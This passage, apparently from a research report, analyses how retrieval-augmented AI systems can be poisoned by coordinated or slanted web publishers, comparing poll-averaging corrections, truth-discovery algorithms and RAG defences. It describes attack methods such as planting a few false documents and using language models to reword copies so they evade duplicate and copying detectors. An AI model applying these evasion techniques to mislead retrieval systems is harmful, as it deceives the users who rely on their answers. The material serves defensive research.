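| Identifiable publishers | A few hundred firms | Millions of sites, some with hidden owners |
| Cost of entry | Interviews cost money | Almost nothing |
| Stable behaviour | Methods shift between elections | A publisher can rewrite a page at any time |
| Independence | Separate samples, similar methods | Copying is common |

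The lack of anchors is the most serious problem. Some web claims have them. A forecast of unemployment can eventually be checked against official statistics, and a court judgment may settle who owned a company. But an anchor is useful only if the source behaves similarly on subjects where nobody can check it. A pollster that leans Republican in Ohio probably leans Republican in Iowa, because it uses the same methods in both. A stem-cell clinic, by contrast, can score well for accurate prices and opening hours while overstating how often its treatment works.

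Fact-checks are a partial substitute, but people choose which claims to check, and they are least likely to check the obscure claims that most often mislead chatbots.

Identifying the publishers is easier, though far from automatic. A system that limits each web address separately would give the company behind the Pravda network about 150 times the limit for a single address. There are only several hundred pollsters, so the staff of a site that averages polls can investigate a suspicious newcomer by hand, as they did with Median Strategies. Nobody can do that for every new website, and the owner of a blocked site can open another.

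A publisher can make a second web page for much less than the cost of a second poll, but the difference is smaller than it looks because polling can also be cheap. James Fishback's campaign paid only $1,575 for polling. The Democratic strategist Lis Smith told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that every candidate in the 2028 presidential race "will have their own cooked poll factory".

Some polling methods need only some of the seven conditions. A volume cap requires the operator to know which pages belong to one publisher, but it doesn't require a scale, a shared question or a known answer. Subtracting a house effect also requires knowing the publisher, along with a scale, a shared question, stable behaviour and some baseline, but not a known answer. Removing an error that most sources share requires regular anchors. The cap is therefore the easiest of the three to use on web pages.

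### Measuring slant in a number

Someone has to decide what counts as success for stem-cell knee injections before a house-effect correction can be applied to clinics' reported success rates. These rates seem suited to the correction, and the obvious approach is to subtract the true rate from each clinic's figure.

Suppose a clinic treats 100 patients and hears back from 60 of them a year later, of whom 51 say their knee is better. The clinic advertises 51 out of 60, or 85%. The rate among all 100 patients would be 51% if none of the missing patients had improved and 91% if all of them had. If a careful study with complete follow-up found 55%, the clinic's slant would be +30 points when the coder used the advertised figure, but −4 when the coder counted the missing patients as failures.

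To compare clinics fairly, a coder would have to record at least the following for each page:

- the condition treated and the type of injection;
- what counted as improvement, and after how long;
- how many patients the clinic treated and how many it followed up.

The coder would then have to convert every figure to a common definition, which is impossible when a page gives only "85% success". Pollsters also define terms differently, such as who counts as a likely voter, but they publish enough about their definitions for averagers to adjust for the differences.

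A clinic's percentage also has no comparison group, unlike the 475-patient trial, whose main result is a difference between the cells and steroid injections. Some of the clinic's patients would have improved anyway, so even an honest 85% would not show how much the injection helps.

Most of the clinics that researchers asked gave no percentage, so their slant can't be measured on this scale, though some may still promise patients a great deal in words. Even a good estimate of one clinic's slant on knee treatment would be hard to reuse, because a slant of 30 percentage points in success rates can't be subtracted from a claim about price or recovery time.

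### Measuring slant in a yes or no

For the false claim that Ukraine's president banned Truth Social, a coder can mark each page as asserting the ban, denying it, reporting that others claim it, or not mentioning it. A house effect is a number and can't be subtracted from these labels, so the correction has to act on the probability that the claim is true.

The standard way to do this is with a likelihood ratio:

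**P(source says yes, if the claim is true) / P(source says yes, if the claim is false)**

The source's "yes" should multiply the odds that the claim is true by the ratio. Suppose a Russian state outlet would report a real ban 90% of the time and a false rumour of one 60% of the time. Its report multiplies the odds by 1.5, which moves a reader from 50% to 60%. If an independent newspaper would report a real ban 80% of the time and a false rumour 4% of the time, its report multiplies the odds by 20 and moves the reader from 50% to 95%.

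The same state outlet could be very informative if it denied the ban, because it has little reason to help Ukraine. If it would deny a real ban 2% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, its denial multiplies the odds that there was no ban by ten. A single house effect per publisher cannot represent this asymmetry. The correction needs at least two likelihood ratios for each publisher, one for "yes" and one for "no", and they could differ by subject.

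These rates are hard to estimate from existing audits. To find out how often the outlet repeats false rumours, a researcher needs a list that includes the ones it ignored. NewsGuard's list contained only falsehoods that the Pravda network had already spread, so an estimate based on it would be 100%, whatever the network's real rate was.

Combining many questions can give a single figure for an outlet's slant. Say a coder takes 40 settled yes-or-no questions about the war and marks which answer favours Russia. If the pro-Russian answer was correct for 10 of them (25%) and the outlet gave it for 36 (90%), the outlet's slant is +65 points. Its pro-Russian answers therefore deserve a heavy discount, but the figure can't correct any individual answer.

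For unsettled questions, the coder doesn't know the 25% figure and would have to use the answers that most other sites give instead. If those sites give the pro-Russian answer 45% of the time, the outlet's measured slant falls from 65 points to 45. The 20-point difference is the c in Jackman's model, and reading more of the same sites would not recover it.

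## Can a source's reliability be estimated without knowing the right answers?

If sources make their mistakes independently and most are right more often than wrong, the pattern of agreement between them is enough to show which ones are reliable. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) uses the name *truth discovery* for methods that resolve conflicts between sources by estimating how reliable each one is. But when several sites repeat one owner's claims, these methods can give the least reliable sites the highest scores.

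### Scoring doctors without the right diagnosis

The idea comes from medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate even when nobody knows the true answer for any patient. Suppose several anaesthetists rate the health of the same patients. In simplified form, the method is a loop:

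1. Guess each patient's true rating by giving every anaesthetist an equal vote.
2. Score each anaesthetist by how often their ratings match the guesses.
3. Guess again, giving more weight to the anaesthetists with higher scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

The full version uses probabilities instead of single guesses, so matching a guess that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.6 of a point. Dawid and Skene call their procedure a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that best explain the ratings. (It is sure to find a good fit to the ratings, which is not the same as finding the truth.)

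*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) explains that the model also gives each rater a separate error rate for each true category. An anaesthetist might often rate sick patients as healthy but rarely rate healthy patients as sick. The Russian state outlet whose denial counted for more than its confirmation would also need separate error rates.

It may seem odd that disagreement alone can reveal who is right. A short derivation shows how, for yes-or-no questions and sources whose accuracy is the same whether the answer is yes or no. Let pᵢ be the accuracy of source i, and let qᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that guesses, and −1 for one that is always wrong. Let gᵢⱼ be the share of questions on which sources i and j agree, minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, gᵢⱼ = qᵢqⱼ.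 With three sources, this gives

**q₁² = g₁₂ × g₁₃ / g₂₃**

Suppose the first source agrees with each of the other two on 68% of questions, and those two agree with each other on 58%. The gaps are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16, so q₁² is 0.81. If q₁ is 0.9, the first source is right 95% of the time and the other two are each right 70% of the time.

However, q₁ could also be −0.9. In that case the first source is right 5% of the time, the other two are right 30% of the time, and the correct answer to every question is the opposite of what it seemed. Both possibilities predict the same pattern of agreement. Polls have the same identification problem before an election, and more answers from the same sources would not solve it here either. The analyst has to assume that the sources are mostly right. Pullin and colleagues' software starts from a weak assumption that each rater is right 60% of the time,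 which is reasonable for anaesthetists.

### How much each vote should count

Once the operator has an accuracy p for a source, the best weight for its vote is the log-odds of its being right:

**w = ln(p / (1 − p))**

If yes and no start equally likely, a "yes" from a source with accuracy p multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1 − p). For independent sources, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights. A source that is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, one at 80% gets 1.39, and one at 95% gets 2.94. A single 95% source therefore outweighs two 80% sources that disagree with it, or seven 60% sources. The weight is zero at 50% accuracy and negative below that.

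Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that no rule makes fewer errors than a suitably weighted majority vote. The proof assumes that the sources err independently, that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and that the operator knows every source's accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich regard only independence as "truly restrictive", because an operator can easily estimate from data how often the answer is yes.

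Having to estimate the accuracies also causes problems. A source that has answered all three of its questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 100%, which would give it infinite weight. For sources with short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, p − ½, which cannot exceed one half.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applies the same formula to language models, using log-odds weights to combine the answers of several models. It proves that a simple majority vote is optimal when all the models are equally accurate.

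Copying breaks the independence assumption: in the test by Shao and colleagues, three exact copies of a report justified no more confidence than one.

### From patient records to the web

Yin, Han and Yu applied this kind of loop to websites in 2007 in an algorithm called TruthFinder. According to *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009), it calculates the probability that at least one of the sites making a claim is right. Two sites that are each 80% reliable would give a claim a probability of 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and a third would raise it to 99.2%. TruthFinder reduces these probabilities with a "dampening factor" because they would otherwise be far too high, but it ignores the sites that give a different answer. In a test on online bookshops, a version of it estimated that the shops were right about a book's authors 91% of the time on average, but the true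 figure in a checked sample was 54%.

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google later ran a similar loop on a much larger part of the web. They collected 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion pages and estimated the reliability of 119 million pages. Each fact had three parts, such as "Barack Obama", "nationality" and "USA". The first two parts form a question and the third is the page's answer, so pages conflict when they give different answers to the same question.

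Sixteen programs extracted the facts, and they introduced far more errors than the pages contained. In an illustration with eight pages and five extraction programs, four pages correctly give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two do not mention it. Because the programs make mistakes, they extract "American" and "Kenyan" 12 times each. A loop that attributed all of these errors to the pages would give some accurate pages low scores.

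The researchers therefore made their model estimate separately whether a page makes a claim and whether the claim is true. If several extraction programs usually agree and two others often report something different, the odd reports are probably extraction errors. An AI system that uses a language model to read pages would also need to estimate these separately, or it could penalise a publisher for the model's misreading.

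The method worked well, at least for ordinary facts. The researchers checked 100 random sites with reliability scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Most of the rest failed because too many of the sampled facts were trivial. Only 20 of the 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links, so the method found reliable sites that few others linked to. It also placed all 15 popular gossip sites they examined in the bottom half for reliability, although 14 were in the top 15% on PageRank.

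These tests don't show how the method would handle a publisher with something to sell, because few people have a commercial reason to lie about facts such as a president's nationality. The researchers also did not try to detect copying, and said that existing techniques needed more work to handle billions of sources.

### Five sites with one owner

Suppose eight sites answer 125 contested yes-or-no questions. Three are independent, and each gets 80% right. The other five belong to one owner, who has a stake in all 125 questions and publishes the false answer every time. On average, all three independent sites will be right on 64 questions, exactly two on 48, exactly one on 12, and none on the remaining question.

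If the loop starts from equal weights, it goes wrong in the first round. The owner's answer gets at least five of the eight votes on every question and wins all 125, so the owner's sites score 100%. Each independent site scores 20%, because it matches the winning answer only on the 25 questions it got wrong. Its log-odds weight becomes −1.39, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no". The loop stops after the second round because the answers are the same as in the first.

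Now suppose the operator counts the five sites as one source, leaving four votes. In the table, ties in the first round count as half credit, and any source that scores below 50% is left out.

| | Five sites counted separately | Five sites counted as one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after the first vote | 0 of 125 | 64, with 48 tied |
| Owner's score after the first vote | 100% | 30% |
| Each independent site's score after the first vote | 20% | 78% |
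| Correct when the loop stops | 0 of 125 | 112 of 125 |

Counting the five as one source restores the honest majority, and the loop then does the rest by discarding the owner's vote and settling the ties. The final 112 is 90%, the best that a majority vote of three such sites can do. (A program that used negative weights would go on to get all 125 right, but only because this invented owner lies every time.)

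Replacing the loop with the exact formula for q₁² would not help. The owner's sites agree with each other on everything, so the formula gives q² = 1 for each of them, meaning always right or always wrong. An operator who assumes that most sites are better than guessing would choose "always right", since that counts five of the eight sites as reliable instead of three.

Researchers have long known about this weakness. *Quality of Information in Mobile Crowdsensing* (2017), a survey of systems that combine reports from people's phones, states that it was still unclear how to handle participants who collude to create a false consensus. Most of the papers it covers assumed that nobody would attack the system.

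### Shared errors as evidence of copying

An operator who wants to count five sites as one must first find out that they belong together. False stories often spread between sites that do not credit each other. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues give the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. In 2009, Dong and colleagues devised a way to detect copying using only the claims that sites make.

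The method detects copying by comparing how probable each shared answer would be with and without it. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful sources will often give the same right answer independently, but they are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake.

For their bookshop test, the researchers assumed that an independent source errs 20% of the time, that there are 100 possible wrong answers to each question, and that a copier copies 80% of its answers. Two independent sources then give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2²/100, or 0.0004. If one copies the other, the probability is about 0.16, which is 400 times as high. The same calculation for the other cases gives these multipliers:

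| What two sources do on one question | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|
| Give the same right answer | × 1.2 |
| Give the same wrong answer | × 400 |
| Give different answers | × 0.2 |

The researchers initially assumed a 20% probability that any two sources are dependent. Five shared right answers would raise that to only 38%, but a single shared wrong answer would raise it to 99%.

The factor is as high as 400 only because there are many possible wrong answers. If the only possible answers are yes and no, the same calculation gives about 4. Sources can also make the same error without copying each other. For example, two stem-cell clinics could both claim a 90% success rate because both want to attract patients. One extension of the method therefore gives less weight to common errors. This makes it better at detecting copying but does not remove the bias the clinics share.

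The algorithm needs some idea of the right answers to tell shared errors from shared truths, so it has to detect copying in the same loop that estimates the answers. In each round, it estimates which sources copy which, discounts the copied votes, guesses the answers and updates its estimate of each source's accuracy. It has to discount copies starting in the first round, because otherwise a heavily copied source can win the first vote, and the algorithm will then treat that source's errors as truths.

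Dong and colleagues demonstrate this with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five, but two others copy a bad source and add some errors of their own. A plain vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five researchers. The algorithm flags the likely copiers immediately and gets all five employers right by the fourth round.

The bookshop test used 24,364 listings from 877 shops, some of which probably copied from others. The researchers checked each method's author lists against the covers of 100 books.

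| Method | Books with the right authors |
|---|---|
| One vote per shop | 71% |
| Votes weighted by estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Copied votes discounted | 83% |
| Both | 87% |

Discounting copies helped more than weighting by accuracy. In a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy without looking for copies did worse than a plain vote, the same failure as in the five-site example. Detecting copies is slower, though, because it compares every pair of sources. Discounting copies and weighting by accuracy together took about three minutes for the bookshops, while the plain vote took 0.2 seconds.

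### What rewriting hides

Rewording an article defeats software that looks for matching text. Metales and colleagues found that it can also make copies more persuasive to an AI system.

Rewording alone would not defeat Dong and colleagues' method, because the method compares claims instead of sentences. If five differently worded articles all give the same false date for an invented meeting, the date still links them. But the owner can also tell a language model to change details that don't matter to the message. Under the bookshop assumptions, one error shared by two articles makes copying 99% likely. If the articles also disagree about four minor details, such as a witness's age or the time of day, each disagreement multiplies the odds of copying by 0.2, and the probability falls to 14%.

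Simulations in the same study show how much such variation helps an attacker. Dong and colleagues added fake sources to a set of 25 others, of which five were independent, and counted how many fakes it took to change one accepted fact. The lead fake was wrong about half of everything else:

- When the other fakes copied it exactly, even 1,000 fakes were not enough.
- When they copied 80% of its answers and picked the rest at random, it took around 500.
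- When they copied only half, it took six.

In 2009, varying half the content of every site would have taken a lot of writing, and random changes would have made many of the articles look silly. A language model can now make plausible changes with little effort. It could even give each site different true background facts, which would leave no disagreements to count and no shared errors except the one the owner cares about.

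If an operator can learn from company records or an investigation that five sites have one owner, it can count their votes as one without comparing their articles. This works even if the articles have been rewritten.

### What a few verified answers add

Verified answers serve as anchors, as election results do for polls. Dawid and Skene's model becomes much simpler when the truth is known, because the operator only has to count. With the default settings that Pullin and colleagues use, a source that answers k of n verified yes-or-no questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of

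**(4.8 + k) / (8 + n)**

The extra terms treat each source as if it had already answered eight questions and got 60% of them right. This prevents a source with a short perfect record from getting infinite weight. FiftyPlusOne applies the same kind of shrinkage to house effects.

Suppose the operator verifies 10 of the 125 contested questions in the five-site example. The owner's sites get none of them right, so their estimated accuracy is 4.8/18, or 27%. An independent site that gets eight right scores 71%. If the loop starts from these scores and ignores sources below 50%, the honest majority wins even though the operator still counts the five sites separately. Verifying two questions would be enough to push the owner's sites below 50%.

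*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) gives more general support for the value of a few checks. It proves that a manager can pick out nearly all the good items using a crowd of raters in which only some are reliable and the rest may be malicious. The number of items the manager must check personally does not grow with the size of the crowd, but halving the share of bad items the manager will tolerate requires roughly four times as many checks. This is encouraging for the web, where the crowd is very large, but in the model the manager asks people to rate particular items, whereas publishers choose their own subjects.

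Known answers also helped in the Google study. Dong and colleagues started their loop with source accuracies based on Freebase, a large database of facts, instead of giving every source the same starting accuracy. The model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.69 on a standard measure of how well it separated true claims from false ones, where 1 is perfect. The gain may be overstated, because Freebase also supplied most of the labels for grading the results.

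### A source can pass the test and still mislead

All this assumes that the verified questions resemble the ones that matter. But a strategic source has no reason to misreport most facts that are easy to verify, like a clinic's opening hours.

Suppose the operator in the five-site example had verified the answers to 10 uncontested questions, and the owner's sites got all of them right. Each of those sites would have an estimated accuracy of 14.8/18, or 82%, compared with 71% for an independent site that got eight right. The log-odds weights would be 1.53 for an owner's site and 0.90 for an independent one.

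Even counting the five sites as one source would no longer be enough. When two independent sites are right and the third is wrong, the true answer gets a weight of 1.80, and the false one gets 0.90 + 1.53, or 2.43. The true answer would win only on the 64 questions that all three independent sites get right, instead of on 112, so in this example testing the sources on the wrong subject is worse than not testing them.

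The 2009 simulations gave similar results. When the lead fake source was right about everything except the targeted fact, and the others copied 80% of its answers, four fakes were enough to change the answer on that fact. Changing the answers on five facts took more than 700, because each additional shared error made the copying easier to detect. The method is therefore weakest against a publisher that lies only on the few questions that matter to it.

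An operator has to estimate *source reliability*, the probability that a source's claim is true, separately for each subject. The operator also has to define the subjects so that claims the publisher has a stake in are scored separately from its other claims. With a single score for "medicine", a clinic's accurate pages about knee anatomy would raise the credibility of the success rates it reports.

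Dividing a source's record by subject leaves few facts in each part to judge it by. In the Google study, 74% of pages supplied fewer than five facts. Dong and colleagues could score a site separately for each type of fact, such as dates of birth, but when there were too few of one type, they combined it with others from the same site. This is sensible when errors come from carelessness, because a site that is sloppy about birthplaces is probably sloppy about birth dates too. But when a source is strategic, its accuracy on facts it has no reason to falsify raises its score on the facts it profits from falsifying.

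When a source has little record on a subject, it would be safer to start the estimate of its reliability from the records of similar publishers on that subject. Pullin and colleagues describe a version of Dawid and Skene's model that bases each rater's estimate partly on the other raters' records. For a new stem-cell clinic, the starting estimate would come from how other clinics' success rates had compared with trial results. The clinic's accuracy about its opening hours would not affect that estimate.

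## Which corrections work when documents are retrieved?

Several methods can stop a single false page from changing an AI system's answer, and at least one does so with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Most fail once false or slanted pages outnumber accurate ones, because they judge each page mainly by whether the other pages agree with it. They also give doubtful sources less weight, or leave them out, instead of subtracting their slant as poll averagers do.

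### Where a correction can act

When someone asks a chatbot how often stem-cell injections help an arthritic knee, the system goes through five steps, and its operator can intervene at any of them.

| Step | Possible correction | Polling equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Index the web | Leave a site out | Ban a polling firm |
| Rank the pages | Move less reliable sites down | Pollster ratings |
| Choose which pages the model reads | Limit the pages from one publisher | Volume cap |
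| Combine their claims | Weight or filter the claims | Weighted average |
| Write the answer | Say who is behind the sources | Mark a poll as partisan |

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds a step in which the operator traces a harmful answer back to the page that caused it.

Excluding sites is the simplest correction, but how well a blocklist works depends on which sites it lists. Mistral says it has one, but its chatbot still cited Chinese state media.

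In an earlier study, PoisonedRAG (2024), as few as five false documents changed the answers of unprotected systems more than 90% of the time, according to *TriShieldRAG* (2026). *TriShieldRAG* combines checks at indexing, retrieval and generation. On 100 questions, these checks cut the attacker's success rate from 79% to 1%, though the attacker did not try to get around them.

### Ranking by type of source

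RAG systems often rank pages by similarity, meaning how closely a page's content matches the question. Similarity takes no account of who published the page. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied it by a prior for each type of source:

**score = similarity × source prior**

The priors included 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A blog post with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45, so it ranks below a government page with a similarity of 0.70, which scores 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. The priors work like pollster ratings, except that the researchers chose them by hand instead of calculating them from past accuracy.

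One test of a reranking method used 120 health documents, ten of which contained false or misleading medical claims. For each of ten questions, the system took the 15 most similar documents, reranked them and kept five. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of false ones fell only from 32% to 28%, and for two questions it rose. After reranking, every question still had at least one false document in its top five.

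That result is disappointing because the test favoured the method. All ten false documents were accurately labelled "AI-generated" or "user-generated", which gave them a low prior. When the researchers gave false documents a more respectable label, the system was worse at keeping them out.

The scheme has no category for sellers, so a stem-cell clinic's page might well count as an "organization report", with a prior of 0.70, without the clinic having to fake its label. The page would then have a higher prior than a blog post by a doctor with nothing to sell.

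### Limiting each publisher's pages

A prior does not stop one publisher from taking several places in the list. If a blog has six pages on the subject, each gets the same prior, and all six can reach the model.

A volume cap is easy to add at this step. The system goes down the ranked list and skips any page whose publisher has already reached its limit. Suppose the model reads ten pages and six come from one publisher. A limit of two would cut that publisher's share from 60% to 20%, and the next four eligible pages would replace the ones removed. Since many models favour a claim just because it appears twice, the cap could affect the answer more than the change in share suggests.

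The cap may make the retrieved pages less relevant, because the replacements rank lower. It would also exclude extra pages from a good medical reference site.

The harder problem is identifying which pages have the same owner. An operator who doesn't know the owners can look for duplicate text instead. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, found that duplicate filters caught all the verbatim copies but missed reworded ones, which misled the models 22.8% of the time, compared with 4.0% for verbatim copies. Making a filter strict enough to catch the last 14.2% of the reworded copies multiplied its false alarms on legitimate pages by nine. Legitimate pages can also have similar text, as when two honest reports describe the same clinical trial.

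### One vote per source

A cap can also apply to votes instead of pages. RA-RAG, a method from Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, gives each source one vote, however many pages it has published:

1. Retrieve the three most relevant pages from each source separately.
2. Have the model answer the question from one source's pages at a time. If the pages don't support the answer, replace it with "I don't know".
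3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
4. Add up the weights of the sources behind each answer, and choose the answer with the highest total.

The weights come from a truth-discovery loop, which the researchers ran beforehand on 200 questions. If there are N sources, one with an estimated accuracy of w gets the weight

**v = N × w − 1**

With nine sources, a source right 90% of the time has a weight of 7.1, and one right 10% of the time has a weight of about zero. This makes sense if there are nine possible answers, because a source that picked one at random would be right 11% of the time.

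The operator decides what counts as a source, which can be a social media account, a news site or, in principle, everything one company owns. RA-RAG therefore combines a volume cap with a reliability rating.

One test used nine invented sources. The good ones were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 10%, and each had pages on only 60% of the questions. The table gives the accuracy of a small Llama 3 model on Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions.

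| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 74% | 74% |
| 4 | 46% | 63% | 70% |
| 5 | 41% | 56% | 67% |
| 7 | 29% | 33% | 56% |

Weighted voting did about as well as it would have using each source's true accuracy. With one bad source, most of the gain over ordinary RAG came from giving each source a single vote. The weights became important only as the number of bad sources grew.

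The loop could find two good sources among seven bad ones because the bad sources rarely agreed with each other. For each question, a bad source picked its false answer at random from nine. When two good sources both answer, they agree on the truth 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Two bad sources agree on the same false answer 9% of the time (0.81 ÷ 9). A single owner running all seven bad sites would remove this advantage, as in the earlier five-site example. The table is good evidence that RA-RAG can handle careless sources, but it doesn't cover colluding ones.

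Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on real claims, using Google News to check them. They estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, compared with 16.5% according to fact-checkers' verdicts. For an account that posts breaking news, they estimated 66%, compared with a true figure of 73.8%. They attribute the larger error to a lack of other coverage of recent events, and expect the same difficulty with specialised subjects.

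Asking the model about each source separately takes 1,000 model calls per question when there are 1,000 sources. Starting with the most reliable sources and stopping once four had given an answer cut this to an average of 8.7 calls, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. The operator would still have to score all the sources first, which takes 200,000 calls for 1,000 sources and 200 questions, and then repeat the scoring as sources change.

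*Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (2026) proposes updating each source's reliability after every round, based on whether its documents passed a check against other sources. This would reveal sooner that a source had changed, for instance because someone hacked a trusted account. But the check only tests whether sources agree, so a slanted majority could improve its rating with each round.

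### Scoring each claim

Even a generally reliable page can contain a false statement. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, therefore score statements instead of sources. Their system breaks each document into short facts with three parts, such as "Donald Duck", "creation year" and "1934", much as Google's researchers did in 2015. A language model then rates each fact from 0 to 10. It considers whether the people and things in it exist, and whether the relationship between them is genuine. The system combines this rating with the fact's relevance to the question:

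**reliability = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × credibility**

It then builds a chain of facts. At each step, a language model receives the most reliable facts not yet in the chain and either adds one or marks the chain as long enough to answer the question. One chain in the study linked a deal with Walt Disney, which let a university use Donald Duck as its mascot, to the year the character was created.

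The researchers tested the system on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and added one false document per question. The table shows how often Llama 3 gave exactly the right answer.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, no false document | 49.9% |
| Ordinary RAG, one false document | 19.3% |
| Fact chains, with credibility supplied by the researchers | 53.4% |
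| Fact chains, with credibility judged by a model | 40.3% |
| Credibility scores in the prompt, judged by a model | 38.5% |

In the third row, the researchers had marked the Wikipedia articles as credible and the false document as not credible. Without those labels, accuracy fell by 13 points, to less than 2 points above the last row, where the system only told the model how credible each document was. On two harder sets of questions, the chains' advantage was 4 to 7 points. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to believe, so a better procedure for using the scores can help only to a limited extent.

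The model that rates the facts has to rely on its training data, which may well include the date Donald Duck first appeared but is much less likely to include one clinic's true success rate. Without that rate, the model can only estimate whether 85% is plausible.

### Answering from each page separately

Other methods keep the pages separate until the last step, so that a false page can't affect the answers drawn from the others. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), Xiang, Wu and colleagues had a model answer a question ten times, using a different page each time. Their system, RobustRAG, then collected the keywords from the ten answers, threw out the rare ones and had the model write a final answer from the rest.

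In the tests with short answers, a keyword stayed if it appeared in at least 20% of the answers or in three answers, whichever was fewer. With ten answers, it had to appear in two. One false page can't add a new keyword by itself, whatever it contains.

This made it possible to prove that the system would correctly answer 38% of the questions in RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, no matter what anyone put in one of the ten pages. Without any attack, the system was right 71% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. It cut the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

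However, the guarantee is narrow. With these settings, two copies of a false page are enough to get its keyword accepted. If only five of the ten pages contain any answer, one copy is enough because the threshold drops to one. Xiang and colleagues say that no such method can work unless useful pages outnumber malicious ones.

Reducing answers to keywords also loses information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the separate answers only to decide which pages to keep. A second, smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives those pages to the main model in full. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked pages.

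The reasoning is simple when the smaller model makes no mistakes. Accurate pages agree with each other, so they form one consistent group. A false page contradicts all of them, so no consistent group can contain both. As long as fewer than half the pages are false, the accurate group is the largest. Real contradiction checks do make mistakes, and Shen and colleagues' proof for that case assumes that at most one-fifth of the pages are false, error rates are low, and there are many pages.

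The table compares the two methods on 100 RealtimeQA questions, using GPT-4o-mini and ten pages per question.

| Method | No false page | False page ranked first | False page ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| Xiang and colleagues | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| Shen and colleagues | 76% | 70% | 76% |

When writing a short biography, the keyword method's quality score fell from 81 to 61 out of 100 even without an attack, while Shen and colleagues' method scored 80.

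The method makes 11 model calls per question instead of one, and up to 45 comparisons between answers. Most of these can run at the same time, so the median delay on a small model rose only from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. That seems acceptable for most uses.

Its protection depends heavily on the search engine. In a version for 50 pages that gives more weight to higher-ranked ones, the selected pages included a malicious page for 61% of questions when that page ranked first, and for 0.8% when it ranked last. Shen and colleagues argue that reaching the top is difficult because search engines have spent two decades fighting manipulation. That may be true of a crude fake, but hospitals' promotional pages already rank well.

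Reading documents separately can also prevent a system from combining facts from them. *Cordon-MAS* (2026), another defence that processes each document separately, answered only 40% to 79% of ordinary questions. It did worst on HotpotQA, where answers depend on facts in different documents.

### Four kinds of publisher

Most of these experiments involved one false page, or several that were false in unrelated ways. A strategic source may instead publish many copies of its own page, or belong to an industry whose members all share the same bias. In a data void, its pages may be the only ones available. The table shows how well the methods should work in each case. The first column is based on the experiments, and most of the others are inferred from how the methods work.

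| Method | One false page | Many copies from one owner | Many slanted publishers | Data void |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priors by source type | Small benefit | Every copy gets the same prior | Helps only if they belong to a low-rated type | No benefit if all pages are of one type |
| One weighted vote per source | Usually outvoted | Works if the operator knows the owner | They outvote accurate sources and gain weight | Repeats the only claim available |
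| Scores for each claim | Partial protection | Every copy gets a similar score | Depends on what the model already knows | The model has little to judge by |
| Separate answers | Usually outvoted | Fails if copies outnumber accurate pages | Discards the accurate minority | Repeats the only claim available |

Publishers can reach a majority more easily than "one page in ten" suggests, because most retrieved pages don't answer the question. In Shen and colleagues' RealtimeQA data, only 26% of the documents for a typical question contained the correct answer word for word, or two to three pages in ten. A publisher with three pages could match them, even if the other pages were harmless.

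A group of slanted publishers can make the contradiction check harmful. Suppose a search returns nine clinics saying that stem-cell injections usually work and one medical review saying that the evidence is mixed. Shen and colleagues' method would keep the clinics and remove the review, which ordinary RAG would have let the model read. Weighted voting has a similar problem, since the clinics support each other and so look reliable. Priors by source type work best of the four here. They would probably move the review to the top of the list, although the clinics would still fill the other places.

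*Cordon-MAS* states that when all the retrieved sources are colluding, nothing in their text can distinguish this from real agreement. The same is true of clinics that exaggerate without colluding. *Cordon-MAS* recommends using information from outside the documents, such as whether a source is peer-reviewed.

If the operator has no such information, the system can still be open about what it found. Shen and colleagues suggest that a system could summarise each view or ask the user a question when it finds several large groups of consistent pages. In a data void there may be only one group, but the answer could say that every source for the success rate sells the treatment. This requires the operator to know what the publishers sell, but not how much they exaggerate.

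### Less weight or a corrected figure

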